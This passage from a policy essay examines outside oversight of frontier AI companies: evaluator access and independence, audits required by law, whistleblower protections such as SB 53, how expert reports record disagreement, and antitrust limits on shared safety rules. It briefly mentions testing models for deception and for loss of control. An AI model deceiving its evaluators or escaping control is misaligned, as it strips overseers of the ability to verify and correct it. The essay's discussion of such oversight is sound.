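The companies and the evaluators had argued about these terms. Amodei had promised that evaluators could publish their main findings "without editorial control". More than 200 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed a letter asking for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. Yet on 5 October, according to Reuters' sources, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic disputed that this was true of all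 its discussions, and OpenAI denied wanting to approve the full text of reports. By 8 October Anthropic seemed to have softened its position, and a week later it announced that it could not veto METR's findings.

If the sources are right, a specific objection was followed by a change that answered it, at least for METR. The letter and the evaluators' power to refuse may both have helped. Anthropic also had Amodei's public promise to keep. Reuters published its story only after the talks had shifted, although its reporters may already have been asking questions.

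The companies' worries about leaks have some basis. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys, though the key only gave access to public models. But some of the precautions under discussion would weaken the scrutiny. Company staff might watch the evaluators at work, which would make it hard for employees to speak frankly to them. METR has asked for private interviews. Another proposal would bar evaluators embedded at one company from working at a rival at the same time. This would protect secrets but make it harder to compare how two companies apply the same standard.

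An evaluator's independence depends partly on money. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should hold no shares in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR takes no payment for its risk assessments but accepts free use of companies' models, which came to roughly $400,000 in credits during the Hugging Face investigation. Even an unpaid evaluator needs a company's cooperation to study its private models. Anthropic also chooses its evaluators, so it might not invite back one it found troublesome.

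Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs raises a more practical problem in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He thinks six people cannot audit a frontier company because they would spend most of their time trying to keep up with its documents. He is right that six people will miss things. But three people spent six days on the Hugging Face investigation, at most 18 working days in total, and a team of six can match that in three days. Embedded evaluators could also follow a dispute from the first warning to the final decision, instead of reconstructing it after an accident.

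### Audits required by law

A company can end a voluntary arrangement when it becomes inconvenient. The White House Accord of September 2026 includes independent evaluation but does not specify how it should work, and nobody can enforce the accord in court. The Decoder reports that in June Amodei had called for compulsory tests by qualified outsiders, covering cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and for a government agency able to block or withdraw a dangerous model.

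SB 315, an Illinois bill that Anthropic backed, would require outside audits. AB 1405, a Californian bill introduced in 2025, proposed that auditors enrol with a state agency, which would also receive reports of misconduct. A register could make it harder for a company to hire an unknown firm that will approve anything, but enrolling does not prove that an auditor understands frontier models. The bills show that legislators want audits, but they are not evidence that audits have corrected a safety standard.

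A legal duty also achieves little if auditors don't have enough access. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for companies to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but doesn't make clear what "appropriate" means. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, warns that without deeper access outsiders may soon be unable to verify companies' claims about loss of control. The terms METR negotiated with Anthropic are more specific than the European code, so legislators could borrow from them.

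### Protection for employees who object

Employees already have the access that evaluators negotiate for, but they can have more to lose by speaking up. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth. That May, the journalist Kelsey Piper revealed in Vox that, under OpenAI's exit documents, departing employees who would not sign could lose their shares. Within days, OpenAI said it would remove the terms and release most former employees from them.

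This is one of the clearer cases of dissent changing a company's rule. The objection was specific, and the new policy addressed it. Publicity helped, but it was about the objection itself, so it is not really a separate explanation. A few weeks later, Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, wrote there that Anthropic had used secret agreements of the same kind. An Anthropic co-founder replied that some severance agreements had included such terms and that the company would not enforce them. The company may have replied to a forum post because many of its staff read the forum.

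In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies, most of them from OpenAI, published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to:

1. make no agreement that forbids criticism about risks;
2. let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation;
3. support a culture of open criticism;
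4. not retaliate against people who go public after other channels have failed.

OpenAI had already dropped its exit terms, so the letter did not cause that change. The letter's main argument was that ordinary whistleblower rules mostly protect people who report illegal acts, but many of the risks that worried the signatories were not illegal.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, partly fills this gap. It protects employees who reasonably believe that a frontier developer's activities pose "a specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk, even if the developer has broken no law. They can report their concerns to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

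However, SB 53 protects only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, and it does not cover going to the press. Jacob Coxon trained models and made his accusations in public, so the law would probably not have protected him if he had kept his job. It also does little for someone who thinks a safety test is badly designed, because a bad test is not always a specific and substantial danger.

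Nobody outside government yet knows how often employees have used the law. From 2027 the attorney general must publish anonymized yearly summaries of their reports. A low number would be hard to interpret, since it could mean that employees had little to report or that they were afraid to report.

### Reports that record disagreement

Governments that cannot inspect AI companies often ask experts to summarise the evidence. Yoshua Bengio chaired the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, to which more than 100 experts contributed. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel. The contributors did not have to agree on everything, and they recorded, for example, that experts differ widely on how likely humans are to lose control of AI. They also described an "evidence dilemma", in which governments may choose useless measures if they act early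 or act too late if they wait.

Recording a disagreement shows the minority view to readers who might otherwise see only the majority's. But a committee can also agree on wording that hides a dispute. A statement that experts disagree could describe an even split or one dissenter among a hundred, and it leaves out what evidence would change anyone's mind.

Climate science provides a cautionary example. In 2007 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change projected a sea-level rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century. The panel left out possible rapid changes in ice-sheet flow because it did not think the published research allowed an estimate. It explained this in the text, but many readers saw only the numbers. Michael Oppenheimer and colleagues argued in *The Limits of Consensus* (2007) that such assessments should describe disagreements more fully, along with extreme possibilities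 that policymakers may need to prepare for.

For a few important disputes, an international report could separately set out each side's estimates, its reasons and the points on which its view depends, as the study of sceptics and concerned forecasters did. Governments might find such a report harder to quote. The 2026 report recommends no particular policy, so its influence on safety standards would be hard to trace. It shows that a large, divided group can describe its disagreements together, but it does not show that doing so has corrected a standard.

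### When agreeing may break the law

US antitrust law also makes it harder for companies to turn a shared opinion about safety into a shared rule, because it forbids agreements that unreasonably restrict competition. If two companies agree to test each other's models, the legal risk is fairly low because both can still sell whatever they like. But a court might treat an agreement not to train models beyond a certain ability like any other agreement to restrict output, because it limits what customers can buy.

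Good intentions are not a complete defence under antitrust law. A society of professional engineers forbade its members to discuss fees until a client had chosen an engineer, and argued that competition on price would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this argument in 1978, because competitors may not restrict competition on the grounds that competition itself is harmful. AI companies that agreed to slow down would have a different case, since they would be restricting a dangerous product directly, but they could not be sure of winning.

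Amodei therefore wants the US government to grant waivers, as Huamani and Chan report. A 1980 dispute about electrical wiring supports Aidan Gomez's objection to letting a few companies write the rules. Members of a fire-safety association were due to vote on whether its model code should allow plastic pipes for wiring. Steel companies, which would have lost pipe sales, recruited about 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal, which failed by 394 votes to 390. The Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that the leading steel company was not immune from antitrust liability. A waiver that covered everything AI companies did in the name of safety could deprive their competitors of this antitrust protection.

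Antitrust law has not prevented all cooperation. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, and a company can admit outside evaluators without asking its rivals. The law is a more serious obstacle to common limits on training, such as those Jakub Pachocki proposed in November. A narrow waiver would at least let companies discuss such limits, and would be safer if competitors and independent researchers could see the proposals and object. Governments could also set the limits themselves, since companies that separately obey a law have not agreed with each other to restrict competition.
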